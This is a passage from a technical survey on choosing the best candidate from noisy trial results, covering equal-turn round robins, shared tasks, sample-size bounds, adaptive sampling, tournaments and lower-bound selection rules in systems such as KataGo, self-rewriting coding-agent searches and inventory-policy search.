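Equal turns make the finalists' plain averages comparable, even if conditions change during the test. With scores between 0 and 1, five finalists need about 1,750 trials each for a 95% chance of finding the best one when it leads by 0.05. Testing them all on the same tasks can cut that number by more than half.

In a round robin, the finalists take turns getting one trial each until all have had the number the tester set beforehand. A finalist's results don't affect how many trials it gets, so its average doesn't have the downward bias of adaptive testing. If the finalists' scores are equally noisy, their averages are equally precise, and the finalist with the highest average also has the highest lower bound.

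### When conditions change

Suppose program B's win rate is always 5 points higher than A's, but the opponents are weaker on the first day than on the second. A has a lucky start, so an adaptive test gives it 80 of the first day's 100 games. On the second day A's average falls, and B gets 80 of the 100 games. The last two rows show the averages if both programs otherwise perform at their true rates.

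| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate, day 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| True win rate, day 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Average in the adaptive test | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Average with equal turns | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Program A is worse than B but finishes 13 points ahead in the adaptive test, because A played mostly weak opponents and B mostly strong ones. *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity* (2023) warns that comparing plain averages after adaptive sampling can produce this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox.

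Qin and Russo (2022) explain in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* that a candidate whose share of the trials never changes has an unbiased average for the whole period of the test. They simulated a week-long experiment with 100 users a day, in which the day of the week affected the results. Equal turns led to a nearly optimal choice. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which tries each candidate with the current probability that it is the best, chose badly, as did an upper-bound rule, even though it corrected for the day. Qin and Russo's own corrected version of Thompson sampling chose well and also gave users better treatments during the week, but that second benefit doesn't matter in a final evaluation whose trials only use computing time.

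The finalists have to take turns, preferably in a random order within each round, as well as play the same number of games. If A plays all its games on Monday and B plays all its games on Tuesday, any difference between the days looks like a difference between the programs.

### The same tasks for everyone

In each round, the tester can give every finalist the same task, opponent or random numbers. An easy task then raises all the scores together and mostly cancels out of the comparison. For the scores X and Y of two finalists on the same task,

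Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The number of trials needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to 1 − ρ.

Suppose A solves 60% of tasks and B solves 55%. If they are tested on separate tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875 per trial. Now suppose they share tasks, and both solve 50% of them, only A solves another 10%, and only B another 5%. The covariance is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.17, a correlation of about 0.70. This reduces the variance of the difference to 0.1475.

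| With 400 tasks each | Separate tasks | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Chance that B finishes ahead | 7.6% | 0.5% |

It would take about 1,320 separate tasks each to compare the programs as precisely as 400 shared ones do.

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. Nelson (2022), in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, demonstrates it on a queue with 100 possible service speeds. A screening procedure narrowed the field to 16 speeds after ten independent runs of each, and to three when the ten runs used common random numbers. The correlations Nelson reports range from 0.85 to 0.97. Nelson adds that procedures using common random numbers usually require equal numbers of runs, so a tester who samples adaptively may lose much of this benefit.

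Sharing tasks makes the comparison between finalists more precise, but not the winner's reported value. If the 400 tasks happen to be easy, every finalist's score is too high. When finalists succeed on opposite kinds of task, sharing makes even the comparison less precise, because the covariance between their scores is negative.

### The sample size

Suppose the best of m finalists leads every rival by at least Δ, and each finalist gets n independent trials with scores between 0 and 1. A rival can win only if its total is at least as high as the best finalist's, although its expected total is at least nΔ lower. The difference between the two totals depends on 2n independent scores, each with a range of 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this is at most

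exp( −2(nΔ)² / (2n) ) = exp(−nΔ²).

There are m − 1 rivals, and the union bound gives

P(wrong choice) ≤ (m − 1) × exp(−nΔ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated error δ and solving for n gives

n = ln( (m − 1)/δ ) / Δ².

For five finalists, a gap of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 4.382/0.0025, or 1,753 trials each and 8,765 in total.

| Gap | Trials each, 5 finalists | Trials each, 20 finalists |
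|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43,821 | 59,402 |
| 0.02 | 10,956 | 14,851 |
| 0.05 | 1,753 | 2,377 |
| 0.10 | 439 | 595 |
| 0.20 | 110 | 149 |

Doubling the gap cuts the number of trials needed to a quarter. Going from five finalists to 20 adds only 36% to each one's trials, but at a gap of 0.05 it raises the total from 8,765 to 47,540. Lowering the error limit δ from 5% to 1% adds comparatively few trials. With five finalists at the same gap, each needs 2,397 instead of 1,753.

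The formula is cautious because it has to hold for every distribution of scores. In the same case, Bechhofer's procedure, which assumes normal scores, needs 934 trials per finalist. With 1,753 trials and win rates near 50%, the actual chance of a wrong choice is below 1%.

The derivation doesn't apply when the finalists share tasks. Hoeffding's inequality would then have to allow for finalists whose scores move in opposite directions, which would double the required number of trials. To benefit from a positive correlation, the tester needs a formula that uses the variance of the paired difference. If that variance is 0.1475 for every rival, as in the example above, Bernstein's inequality reduces the requirement from 1,753 trials each to 579. The tester would have to know the variance, or estimate it from earlier trials and leave some margin.

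### What to do with a near-tie

Nobody knows the gap beforehand, and it may be tiny. By the formula, separating two programs with win rates of 0.600 and 0.599 would take about 3 million games each, yet choosing the weaker one would lose only one more game in a thousand on average.

The tester can instead set Δ to the smallest loss that matters. If that is 0.05, then with 1,753 trials each, the chance of choosing a finalist 0.05 or more below the best is at most 5%, however close the others are. This follows from applying the same proof only to the finalists at least that far behind. If the top two averages are nearly equal, the tester can keep the leader and stop, or choose between them on speed, cost or simplicity. Choosing a cheaper finalist whose average is 0.01 below the leader's raises the limit on the loss from 0.05 to 0.06.

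Nelson gives an example with four designs for a failure-resistant system and a tolerance of 1,000 time units. Rinott's procedure gave each design between 625 and 1,244 runs, with more for the noisier ones. The top design lasted 9,755 units on average and the runner-up 9,411. We can be 95% confident that the top design is within 1,000 units of the best. The result doesn't establish that it is the best, because the 344-unit difference is well within the tolerance.

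Nelson warns against repeating a screening test with more and more runs until one candidate remains. Stopping early requires a rule that accounts for repeated checks of the results, such as Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold.

### Would adaptive sampling do better?

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2009), in *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits Problems*, compared testing for a good final choice with testing for good results along the way. In the longer version of 2011, Bubeck and colleagues combined two ways of allocating n trials with three rules for the final recommendation. Their upper-bound sampling always tries the candidate with the highest value of

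μ̂_i + √( α × ln t / n_i ),

where t is the number of the current trial and α > 1 controls how much the method explores. The table shows how fast their limits on expected regret fall.

| Final recommendation | After equal turns | After upper-bound sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Exponentially in n | As a power of n that depends on the gaps |
| Most trials | Not applicable | As n to the power −2(α − 1), once n is large |
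| Random, in proportion to trials | Not applicable | As (ln n)/n |

The last two rules make no sense after equal turns, since all the counts are the same.

Upper-bound sampling gives weak-looking candidates only about ln n of the n trials, so no recommendation rule can make the chance of choosing the wrong candidate shrink exponentially with n. A candidate that succeeds 60% of the time fails all its first k trials with probability 0.4ᵏ. If k grows like ln n, this probability shrinks only as a power of n. With equal turns, k grows in proportion to n, so the probability shrinks exponentially.

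This advantage appears only when n is large. In Bubeck and colleagues' simulations with 20 candidates, each repeated 10,000 times, upper-bound sampling did better at moderate budgets because it soon concentrated on the good candidates. Equal turns were sometimes competitive below about 80 trials. After upper-bound sampling, recommending the candidate with the highest average worked better in practice than recommending the most-tried one, although the most-tried rule has the better proven limit.

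The limits don't help in planning a final. With five finalists, a gap of 0.05 and α = 2, the limit for the most-tried rule applies only after about 195,000 trials, when the limit for equal turns is already below 10⁻⁴².

With two finalists, there is little reason to abandon equal turns. Kaufmann and colleagues note that equal sampling is efficient in some two-candidate problems, where the test becomes an ordinary comparison of paired samples. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that for scores of 0 and 1 no method does at least as well as equal turns on every problem and better on some. A method that splits its trials unequally when the two candidates are almost tied does worse than equal turns on some problem, while the error of a method that splits near-ties equally can't fall faster than that of equal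 turns on any problem. *Box Thirding* cites a result of this kind without limiting it to two candidates, but the proof covers only two.

With more finalists, the efficiency of equal turns depends on how close the finalists are. In the earlier example with one close rival and three weak ones, equal turns needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of trials. If all four rivals are equally far behind, equal turns need only 11% more trials than the ideal split, by the same calculation. Adaptive sampling therefore saves fewer trials when the search has already removed the weak candidates.

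Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, describe the elimination designs that, as noted earlier, beat equal turns for three or more candidates with normal scores of equal variance. One of them, for K candidates, works as follows:

1. Divide K/(2(K − 1)) of the trials equally among all the candidates.
2. Drop the one with the lowest average.
3. Divide the remaining trials equally among the rest.
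4. Choose the highest average over both stages.

With five finalists and 8,765 trials, each finalist gets about 1,096 trials before one is dropped, and the remaining four end with about 1,917 each instead of the 1,753 they would get from equal turns throughout. The proof applies in the limit of very many trials, and it doesn't cover every elimination method. Successive rejects, for example, does worse than equal turns when all the inferior candidates are equally good. The extra 9% of trials is a small gain, but the design is hardly more complicated than a plain round robin.

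### Large fields and heavy noise

Adaptive sampling saves much more when the final includes a whole population. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, studied the choice of a winner at the end of an evolutionary run. They simulated populations of 2 to 4,096 individuals, with true values that followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and allowed 8,192 evaluations in total. Their best practical method, candidate selection, evaluates everyone once and then repeats these steps:

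1. Find the leader and the runner-up by average.
2. For each individual, square the difference between its average and the leader's, and multiply by its number of evaluations. For the leader, use the difference from the runner-up.
3. Evaluate the individual with the smallest result once more.

A small result means the comparison is still uncertain. When the evaluations run out, the method chooses the individual with the highest average. The next table shows how many evaluations equal turns needed to choose equally good individuals, as a multiple of the number this method needed.

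| Standard deviation of noise | 32 individuals | 256 individuals | 1,024 individuals | 4,096 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 99 | 171 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 32 | 34 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Equal turns lose little value in the case that gave the factor of 171. With 4,096 individuals, they allow only two evaluations each, but at that noise level the shrinkage formula implies that the chosen individual still reaches about 94% of the best available value on average. The many extra evaluations only make up the small remaining difference. The loss is serious at a noise level of 8 with 256 individuals, where equal turns reached little more than half of the best available value.

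Candidate selection performed almost as well as a Bayesian method that knew the distribution of true values and the noise. But at a noise level of 8, it did worse with 1,024 individuals than with 512, even though the best individual in the larger population is better on average, because it used too many evaluations finding out which individuals were worth testing. This supports reducing the number of candidates before the final, but results for hundreds of individuals don't show how much a final among five would gain.

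Branke, Chick and Schmidt, in *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, tested smaller fields. One of the leading methods in their comparison is optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA):

1. Give every candidate a few trials, preferably at least six.
2. For each candidate, estimate how much the probability of a correct choice would rise if it alone got more trials and all the averages stayed the same.
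3. Give the next trial to the candidate with the largest rise, and update the estimates.
4. Stop when the budget runs out or the evidence is strong enough, and choose the highest average.

A variant uses the expected loss instead of the probability of a correct choice. Equal turns were optimal with two equally noisy candidates, but were the least efficient allocation in the comparison with ten candidates. The next table gives the average total number of trials needed to reduce the expected loss to 0.01 in random problems with five candidates, where the noise in a single trial had a standard deviation of about 1.

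| Procedure | Trials |
|---|---|
| Equal turns, fixed total | 291 |
| OCBA for expected loss, fixed total | 164 |
| The same, stopping when the estimated loss is small | 94 |
| The same, with correct prior information | 79 |

Stopping early saves about the same share of trials as allocating them better, and Branke and colleagues found that it also makes equal turns much more efficient. They advise against equal turns for general use, but their trials were independent and conditions never changed, so they did not test two of the main benefits of a round robin. A correlation of about 0.44 between the finalists' scores would reduce the 291 trials by as much as switching to OCBA did.

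Testers can get part of both advantages by giving the survivors equal turns and occasionally dropping a finalist. In Qin and Russo's simulation, a round robin that removed candidates once they were very unlikely to be the best also chose well, even though conditions changed from day to day. *Data-driven Design of Randomized Control Trials with Guaranteed Treatment Effects* (2024) proposes a trial with one cut and equal randomisation before and after it. This design outperformed single-stage trials on synthetic and real data, and it doesn't require organisers to update assignment probabilities after each result. For a handful of close finalists, it seems more sensible than a fully adaptive design, especially if trials run in parallel or conditions may drift.

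### Finalists that play each other

Game programs and bidding strategies can compete directly. In an all-play-all tournament, every entrant meets every other equally often, and the entrant with the highest average score wins. A tournament with m entrants has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five entrants, 190 for 20 and 4,950 for 100.

An entrant's score now depends on who else takes part. Suppose three programs have these win rates against each other:

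| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | – | 0.175 |

A beats both B and C more often than not, but B wins the tournament because it beats the weak program C so reliably. A would win if C withdrew, and B's lead would grow if someone entered several copies of C.

*Analysis of Search Heuristics in the Multi-Armed Bandit Setting* (Brandt, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name, Condorcet winner, for an entrant like A that beats every other entrant more than half the time. A Condorcet winner may not exist. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three win 50% of their games on average, and playing more games would only give stronger evidence that they are tied.

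When a Condorcet winner exists, the tester might hope to avoid the full tournament by letting a current champion face random challengers, with the winner of each game staying on. Brandt and colleagues show that this works badly with noisy games. If the best of n entrants beats each of the others with probability 1 − p, it is champion for only

(1 − p) / (1 − p + (n − 1)p)

of the time in the long run. With 20 entrants and a 90% win rate, that is 32%. Deciding each challenge by the best of nine games raises it to 98%. If the best entrant's win rate is only slightly above one half, at 1/2 + d, the number of games per challenge has to grow in proportion to (ln n)/d².

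Laureti, Mathiesen and Zhang, in *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources*, estimated how many games are needed when repeated all-play-all rounds gradually eliminate the weaker entrants. As the field shrinks, the survivors become more alike, so each round needs more games to separate them. For N entrants, the total number of games grows in proportion to N² ln N under a common model of win probabilities.

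One study compared repeated all-play-all rounds with two other methods. The first pairs entrants at random, replaces each loser with a copy of the winner, and regularly brings back eliminated entrants. The second chooses the pair whose next game should most reduce the uncertainty about who is best. In the study's tests, the best entrant beat each of the others either 60% or 55% of the time, and the others were equally good. Both methods needed fewer games than all-play-all rounds for a 60% chance of finding the best entrant. The second method's number of games grew roughly in proportion to the number of entrants, but it relied on knowing the win probabilities in advance. A complete round for five finalists takes only ten games, so reducing the number of games matters mainly when there are many entrants.

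A fixed panel of opponents avoids some of these problems. Every finalist plays the same panel equally often, so the number of games grows in proportion to the number of finalists, and a finalist's score doesn't change when another enters or withdraws. The sample-size formula applies again, with the true mean defined as the average win rate against that panel. The ranking still depends on the choice of panel, so the panel should resemble the opponents the winner will face in use.

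## What happens when working systems pick their final answer by a lower bound?

Several systems that choose by a lower bound have beaten their rivals in published comparisons, but these compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the rule itself contributed. The recorded choices show more about how the rule behaves. A strict lower bound passes over candidates with perfect scores on only a handful of tests, but it can't correct a score that is wrong for reasons other than noise.

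### Choosing a move

Game programs must choose a move from noisy scores on every turn. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. On each visit it works down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest total of average value plus a bonus for having had few visits. It then evaluates the position it reaches, by random play or with a neural network, and updates the averages along the path. The program thus samples moves by upper bounds during the search, but when time runs out it must play one move, and the bonus no longer serves any purpose.

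A program can choose the move with the highest average value (the "max child"), the most visits (the "robust child") or the highest lower bound (the "secure child"). These can be three different moves, as in this example, where the lower bound is two standard errors below the average and each visit scores 0 or 1.

| Move | Visits | Average value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
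| B | 150 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| C | 10 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

C is the max child, A the robust child and B the secure child. The move with the highest average usually also has the most visits, because the search keeps returning to moves with high averages. The two differ when the search finds a good move late, as with B, which has not had time to catch up with A in visits. Choosing by the lower bound can select B without relying on C's average, which comes from ten visits. In the simulations by Bubeck and colleagues described earlier, choosing the highest average worked better than choosing the most visits after upper-bound sampling, but those simulations didn't include a lower-bound rule.

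The standard error is also less reliable here than in a series of separate trials. As the tree below a move grows, the program finds better replies for both sides, so the later visits don't have the same mean as the earlier ones.

### KataGo against a perfect player

It is hard to check any of these guides on most Go positions because nobody knows the correct move. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into separate areas. An exact solver can work out each area and find the winning moves. In the basic puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so any mistake loses the game.

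The experiment tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a strong and a weak neural network. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo found a winning move, averaged over five runs. "Alone" means the program played the network's first suggestion without search.

| Positions | Number | Weak, alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
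| Textbook puzzles | 22 | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| The same, with areas clearly separated | 22 | 36% | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Parts of one large puzzle | 371 | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the two sets of puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In matches against the solver, KataGo with 500 visits per move kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-play positions.

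For two puzzles that KataGo got wrong, the paper tracks each move's value, lower bound and visits through more than 200,000 visits. The first puzzle has one winning move. KataGo's estimate for it rose and then fell again, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to a losing move. Every move's win rate and lower bound stayed below 0.4, so KataGo evaluated a won position as lost. In the second puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but that move's value fell as the search deepened, and KataGo switched to a losing move. The losing moves kept high values and high lower bounds throughout.

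Neither the lower bound nor the visits could correct a wrong value. After 100,000 visits, two standard errors come to at most about 0.003, so the secure child and the max child are almost always the same move. The wrong values came from the network's approximation error, discussed in earlier sections. It had not learned the relative worth of some moves and often preferred a simple capture to a slightly better move.

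Two failures aren't enough to show which rule is best on average. Finding out would require applying all three rules to the same finished searches and counting how many winning moves each one picks. Husna and Müller compared networks and amounts of search, not selection rules.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

In program search, the candidates with the best records at the end are often the newest and least tested. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software, rewrite their own code. Each new version joins a family tree. At every step the system either creates another version or tests an existing one on a single task. After N tests, it adds a version if the tree has no more than N^0.6 agents. That allows about 55 agents after 800 tests, an average of about 15 tests each.

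The system chooses which agent to test by Thompson sampling, described earlier, so the tests are spread very unevenly, with more going to agents that start well. It chooses which agent to modify in the same way, but pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants (together, its "clade"), because a mediocre agent can have excellent offspring.

The system makes its final choice with the Beta-posterior rule described earlier, returning the agent with the highest ε-percentile. Wang and colleagues set ε to 1, presumably meaning the 1st percentile, since the 100th percentile is 1 for every agent and so all of them would tie.

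The system was compared with two earlier ones, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which both returned the agent with the highest average score. All three started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests.

| Final agent from | Software repair, 60 tasks | Programming exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
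| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

This is weak evidence for the percentile rule. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on software repair is two tasks out of 60, and SICA ran into repeated errors there after 360 tests. The systems also search differently. On the repair tasks, the pooled clade score had a correlation of 0.78 with the best result among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.44 and 0.29 for the scores that guided SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The better search could explain the whole difference in results. Wang and colleagues adopted the percentile rule without trying another final rule on the same tree.

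A longer run, with 8,000 tests on 500 repair tasks, raised the success rate on those tasks by 8.2 percentage points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the same agent scored 40.1%, which was 5.3 points higher than its ancestor's 34.8%.

Wang and colleagues also report a bias that makes agents with few test results look better than they are. Many tests run in parallel, and easy tasks tend to finish first, so an agent's earliest results come mostly from easy tasks. Many agents succeeded on their first ten tasks, but their averages then fell quickly. After more than 50 tests, the bias was hardly noticeable.

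The 1st percentile is not strict enough to deal with this bias alone. It is 0.66 for an agent that passes ten of ten tests, but only 0.42 for one that passes 34 of 60, which is about the level of the best agents in the shorter run. An agent that had finished only ten easy tasks would therefore be chosen over them. The main protection is probably the sampling, which keeps testing an agent with a perfect record until it fails. An agent that appears just before the budget runs out does not get this extra testing.

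### A perfect score on 15 tasks

The later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has examples of such late arrivals. It kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of allocating tests but changed how agents rewrite themselves. An agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or take a task it failed and study how an agent from another family handled it. In a search with 200 tests and 24 agents, two agents scored 1.00, one on 15 tasks and the other on four, but the system returned an agent that scored 0.91 on 35 tasks. The two agents with perfect scores were numbers 20 and 23 of the 24, so the search had apparently created them late.

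Liu and colleagues give a similar record for three other searches: one by the Huxley-Gödel Machine and two by versions of their own system, each with one kind of comparison switched off. The next table shows low percentiles for the chosen agent and the perfect scorer it beat, calculated from a uniform prior. The success counts follow from the paper's rounded averages.

| Search | Chosen | Passed over | 5th percentile, chosen and passed over | 1st percentile, chosen and passed over |
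|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Mendel system | 32 of 35 | 15 of 15 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.747, 0.750 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 10 of 14 | 5 of 5 | 0.49, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.46 |
| Without comparison across tasks | 42 of 50 | 2 of 2 | 0.73, 0.37 | 0.69, 0.22 |
| Without comparison across families | 14 of 16 | 2 of 2 | 0.67, 0.37 | 0.59, 0.22 |

For a perfect record on n tasks, the p-quantile is p^(1/(n + 1)), so the 5th percentile for 15 out of 15 is 0.05^(1/16), or 0.83, which is higher than the chosen agent's 0.80. The two are almost equal at the 1st percentile, and the chosen agent has the higher bound only below about the 0.84th percentile. In the second search, 10 out of 14 has a higher bound than 5 out of 5 only below about the 0.08th percentile.

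So the 1st percentile, apparently the original system's setting, doesn't reproduce two of the four choices. *Mendel Gödel Machine* lists no percentile among its settings. A much stricter percentile would fit the records, and so would a minimum number of tests. Hoeffding's lower bound, with K = 24 and δ = 0.05, also favours the chosen agent in every row. It gives 0.60 against 0.52 in the first search and 0.22 against 0.17 in the second. This agreement doesn't show that Liu and colleagues used that bound. But the choice of agent depends heavily on the size of the penalty, since two lower-bound rules that both sound cautious would have returned different agents.

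It is unclear whether the agent that solved 32 out of 35 tasks was a good choice. It later solved 93.3% of all 225 programming exercises, so its search score was not inflated. But under a uniform prior, the agent that solved 15 out of 15 has a 78% chance of being better. That figure is probably too high, because the uniform prior does not account for the similarity between related agents, and easy tasks may have helped the newer agent. An agent with a true success rate of 93.3% would also solve 15 tasks in a row more than a third of the time. Running both agents on the rest of the 60 search tasks would have taken 70 more tests and given a fairer comparison.

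The chosen agents in the other three searches had averages of 0.71, 0.84 and 0.88. On the 60-task set they scored 77.9%, 79.7% and 74.6%, so the one with the highest search average of the three came last. Its search average came from only 16 tasks. Preferring it to an agent with two tests was sensible, but 16 tests were too few for a good estimate.

The full Mendel system's final agent scored 93.2% on the programming exercises and 78.3% on software repair, compared with 77.9% and 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. Liu and colleagues report what they call the "best-belief" agent for both systems and attribute the gain to the new ways of rewriting code. They did not separately test the rule for picking the final agent.

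### AutoMMemo

Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience*, use a lower bound in its plainest form. Their system, AutoMMemo, searches for programs that manage an AI agent's memory by deciding what to store from past tasks and what to retrieve for a new one. A full evaluation gives a memory program a set of past episodes and measures the agent's average score on a batch of other tasks. At each of 20 steps, the system either creates a new program or evaluates an old one again. At the end it returns the program with the highest value of

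μ̂_i − 0.2 × √( ln N / n_i ),

where n_i is the number of full evaluations of program i and N is the total for all programs. During the search, the same expression with a plus sign helps to decide which program to evaluate again.

With N = 20, the penalty is 0.35 after one evaluation, 0.24 after two and 0.20 after three. A program that scored 0.58 in its only evaluation would therefore rank below one that averaged 0.50 over two. The penalty doesn't depend on how many tasks a full evaluation contains, although an average over 50 tasks is much steadier than an average over 10.

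Over four benchmarks, the search used 37 of its 80 steps to re-evaluate programs. On one benchmark it created only seven programs and used the other 13 steps for repeats. Each repeat uses the same batch of tasks, so a program that happens to suit the batch keeps its advantage while its penalty shrinks.

The final scores come from separate test tasks, so the selection doesn't inflate them. The table gives success rates in percent for one language model. ALMA is an earlier system that also searches for memory programs.

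| Benchmark | No memory | ALMA | AutoMMemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (using websites) | 36.3 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 22.3 | 24.3 | 45.3 |
| AgentVista (visual reasoning) | 10.9 | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| MMSearch-Plus (visual search) | 5.8 | 7.4 | 11.5 |

ALMA selected its final program by validation score, but it also handled only text and searched in a different way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lower bound. Sui and colleagues also tested their own search without the step in which a language model diagnoses a program's failures. The AgentVista score fell from 14.4% to 12.8%, but both versions used the lower-bound rule. They justify the rule as a way to avoid choosing a program that scored well in too few evaluations. That is a good reason, but they didn't measure the rule's benefit.

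### Certifying a replacement

A system can also use a lower bound to decide which candidates are safe enough to consider, then make the final choice by another rule. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for inventory policies, the rules a shop or factory uses to decide how much stock to order. A language model writes new policies as short programs. The system replays each one on past demand and compares its cost with that of a reference policy the manager chose.

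The gain of a candidate is the reference policy's cost minus its own, averaged over m replayed demand histories. If no single gain or loss exceeds B, the confidence radius is

B × √( 2 × ln(2N/δ) / m ),

where N is the largest number of comparisons the search can make. Huang and colleagues add a margin ξ for the difference between past and future demand, which more replays can't remove. The system then works as follows:

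1. Start with the classical policies and the one now in use, and make the most promising certified policy the champion.
2. Generate a new policy and replay it.
3. Make it the champion if the lower bound on its gain over the reference is at least ξ, and the lower bound on its gain over the current champion is at least ξ plus a required improvement ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search budget runs out.
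5. Among all policies whose lower bound against the reference is at least ξ, use the one with the highest upper bound. If there are none, use the reference.

Step 5 chooses by the upper bound, but every policy has the same number of replays, so adding the radius doesn't change their order. The lower bound is used only to decide which policies qualify. If all the intervals hold and ξ is large enough, the chosen policy costs no more on average than the reference.

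This formula makes it very hard for a new policy to qualify. With six starting policies and 60 rounds, the search can make up to 125 comparisons. At δ = 0.05 and 100 replays, the radius is 0.41 × B, so a new policy would qualify only if its average saving were over 41% of the largest possible saving. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues adjust the radius for short histories. The guarantee then applies only if the adjusted intervals still contain the true values with the stated probability.

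The tests of InvEvolve used 30 artificial cases, with 100 days of past demand for developing a policy and the next 30 days for judging it. InvEvolve's policy cost less than the best of five classical policies in 25 cases, or 83%. In those cases it saved 15.9% on average. On real retail data it beat classical policies in 67% of comparisons. The guarantee covers only the comparison with the reference policy and allows for some errors, so the five losses on artificial data don't contradict it.

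These results don't show what the certification contributed. The same language model without the special training won only 13 of the 30 cases, so the training accounts for much of the success. Testing the lower bound would require running the same search with and without it, then comparing the average cost and how often the new policy was worse than the old one. A safety check like the lower bound may well raise the average cost slightly while preventing some expensive mistakes.

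The 83% may also be inflated by selection. Huang and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and used the best one. On these 30 cases, an earlier version won 62% and a later one 67%. If they chose the best version by its score on the same 30 cases, some of its lead over the other two is probably luck.

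## How should a fixed budget be split between search and final selection?

Trials are more useful in the search while new proposals still bring large improvements. They are more useful in a final comparison of the leading candidates once those improvements slow down and the search scores are too noisy to separate the leaders. Two experiments from October 2026 tested parts of this split on programs and instructions for language models. A final comparison improved the result in one experiment, but confirming each change during the search did not improve it in the other.

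### Rough scores first, a full comparison later

Luo and colleagues call their method EvalAlloc. They tested it on four benchmarks: answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), checking claims (HoVer), reading comprehension (DROP) and following precise instructions (IFBench). Two existing search programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, generated the scaffolds. Each combination of benchmark and search program had three independent runs of 80 proposals. EvalAlloc handles the scoring in four steps:

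1. Score the first ten working scaffolds on all 300 search tasks.
2. Find the 54 most informative tasks, which are roughly those that some scaffolds solve and others fail.
3. Score each later scaffold on these 54 tasks and six others. A statistical model predicts its results on the remaining 240.
4. After the search, compare all working scaffolds by successive halving on 30, 60, 120 and finally 300 tasks, keeping 30, 15, 8 and then one. Results from the search count, so only missing ones cost anything.

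If all 80 proposals work, the search uses 7,200 task runs, or 30% of the 24,000 that full scoring would take. The next table gives the average test score over the four benchmarks and the task runs used as a percentage of those 24,000 (slightly more for AdaEvolve). Full scoring can use less than 100% because broken programs use no runs.

| Scoring method | ShinkaEvolve: score | Cost | AdaEvolve: score | Cost |
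|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, keep the last working scaffold | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |
| Halving after an unscored search | 0.678 | 22% | 0.640 | 23% |
| A random half of the tasks | 0.691 | 42% | 0.689 | 49% |
| All tasks | 0.697 | 84% | 0.709 | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 44% | 0.723 | 46% |

EvalAlloc scored slightly higher than full scoring with about half the task runs, but the results varied widely between runs. On HoVer with ShinkaEvolve, its three runs had a standard deviation of 0.085. Based on the published standard deviations, the standard error is about 0.014 for its lead of 0.011 with ShinkaEvolve, and about 0.019 for its lead of 0.014 with AdaEvolve. But EvalAlloc had the higher mean in all eight combinations, which would happen once in 256 times if each comparison were a coin toss. A small real gain is possible, but it is safer to conclude only that halving the number of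 task runs did no visible harm. In computation, EvalAlloc used 65% of full scoring's tokens (the units of text a model processes) with ShinkaEvolve and 45% with AdaEvolve.

Removing the final comparison lowered the average score with ShinkaEvolve from 0.708 to 0.691 and the cost from 44% to 27%. Both versions chose from the same searches, so lucky searches can't explain the difference. The score fell on all four benchmarks, but HoVer accounts for half of the average loss, and Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the test with AdaEvolve. On DROP, raising the search's share from 30% to 40% of the full cost brought no consistent improvement.

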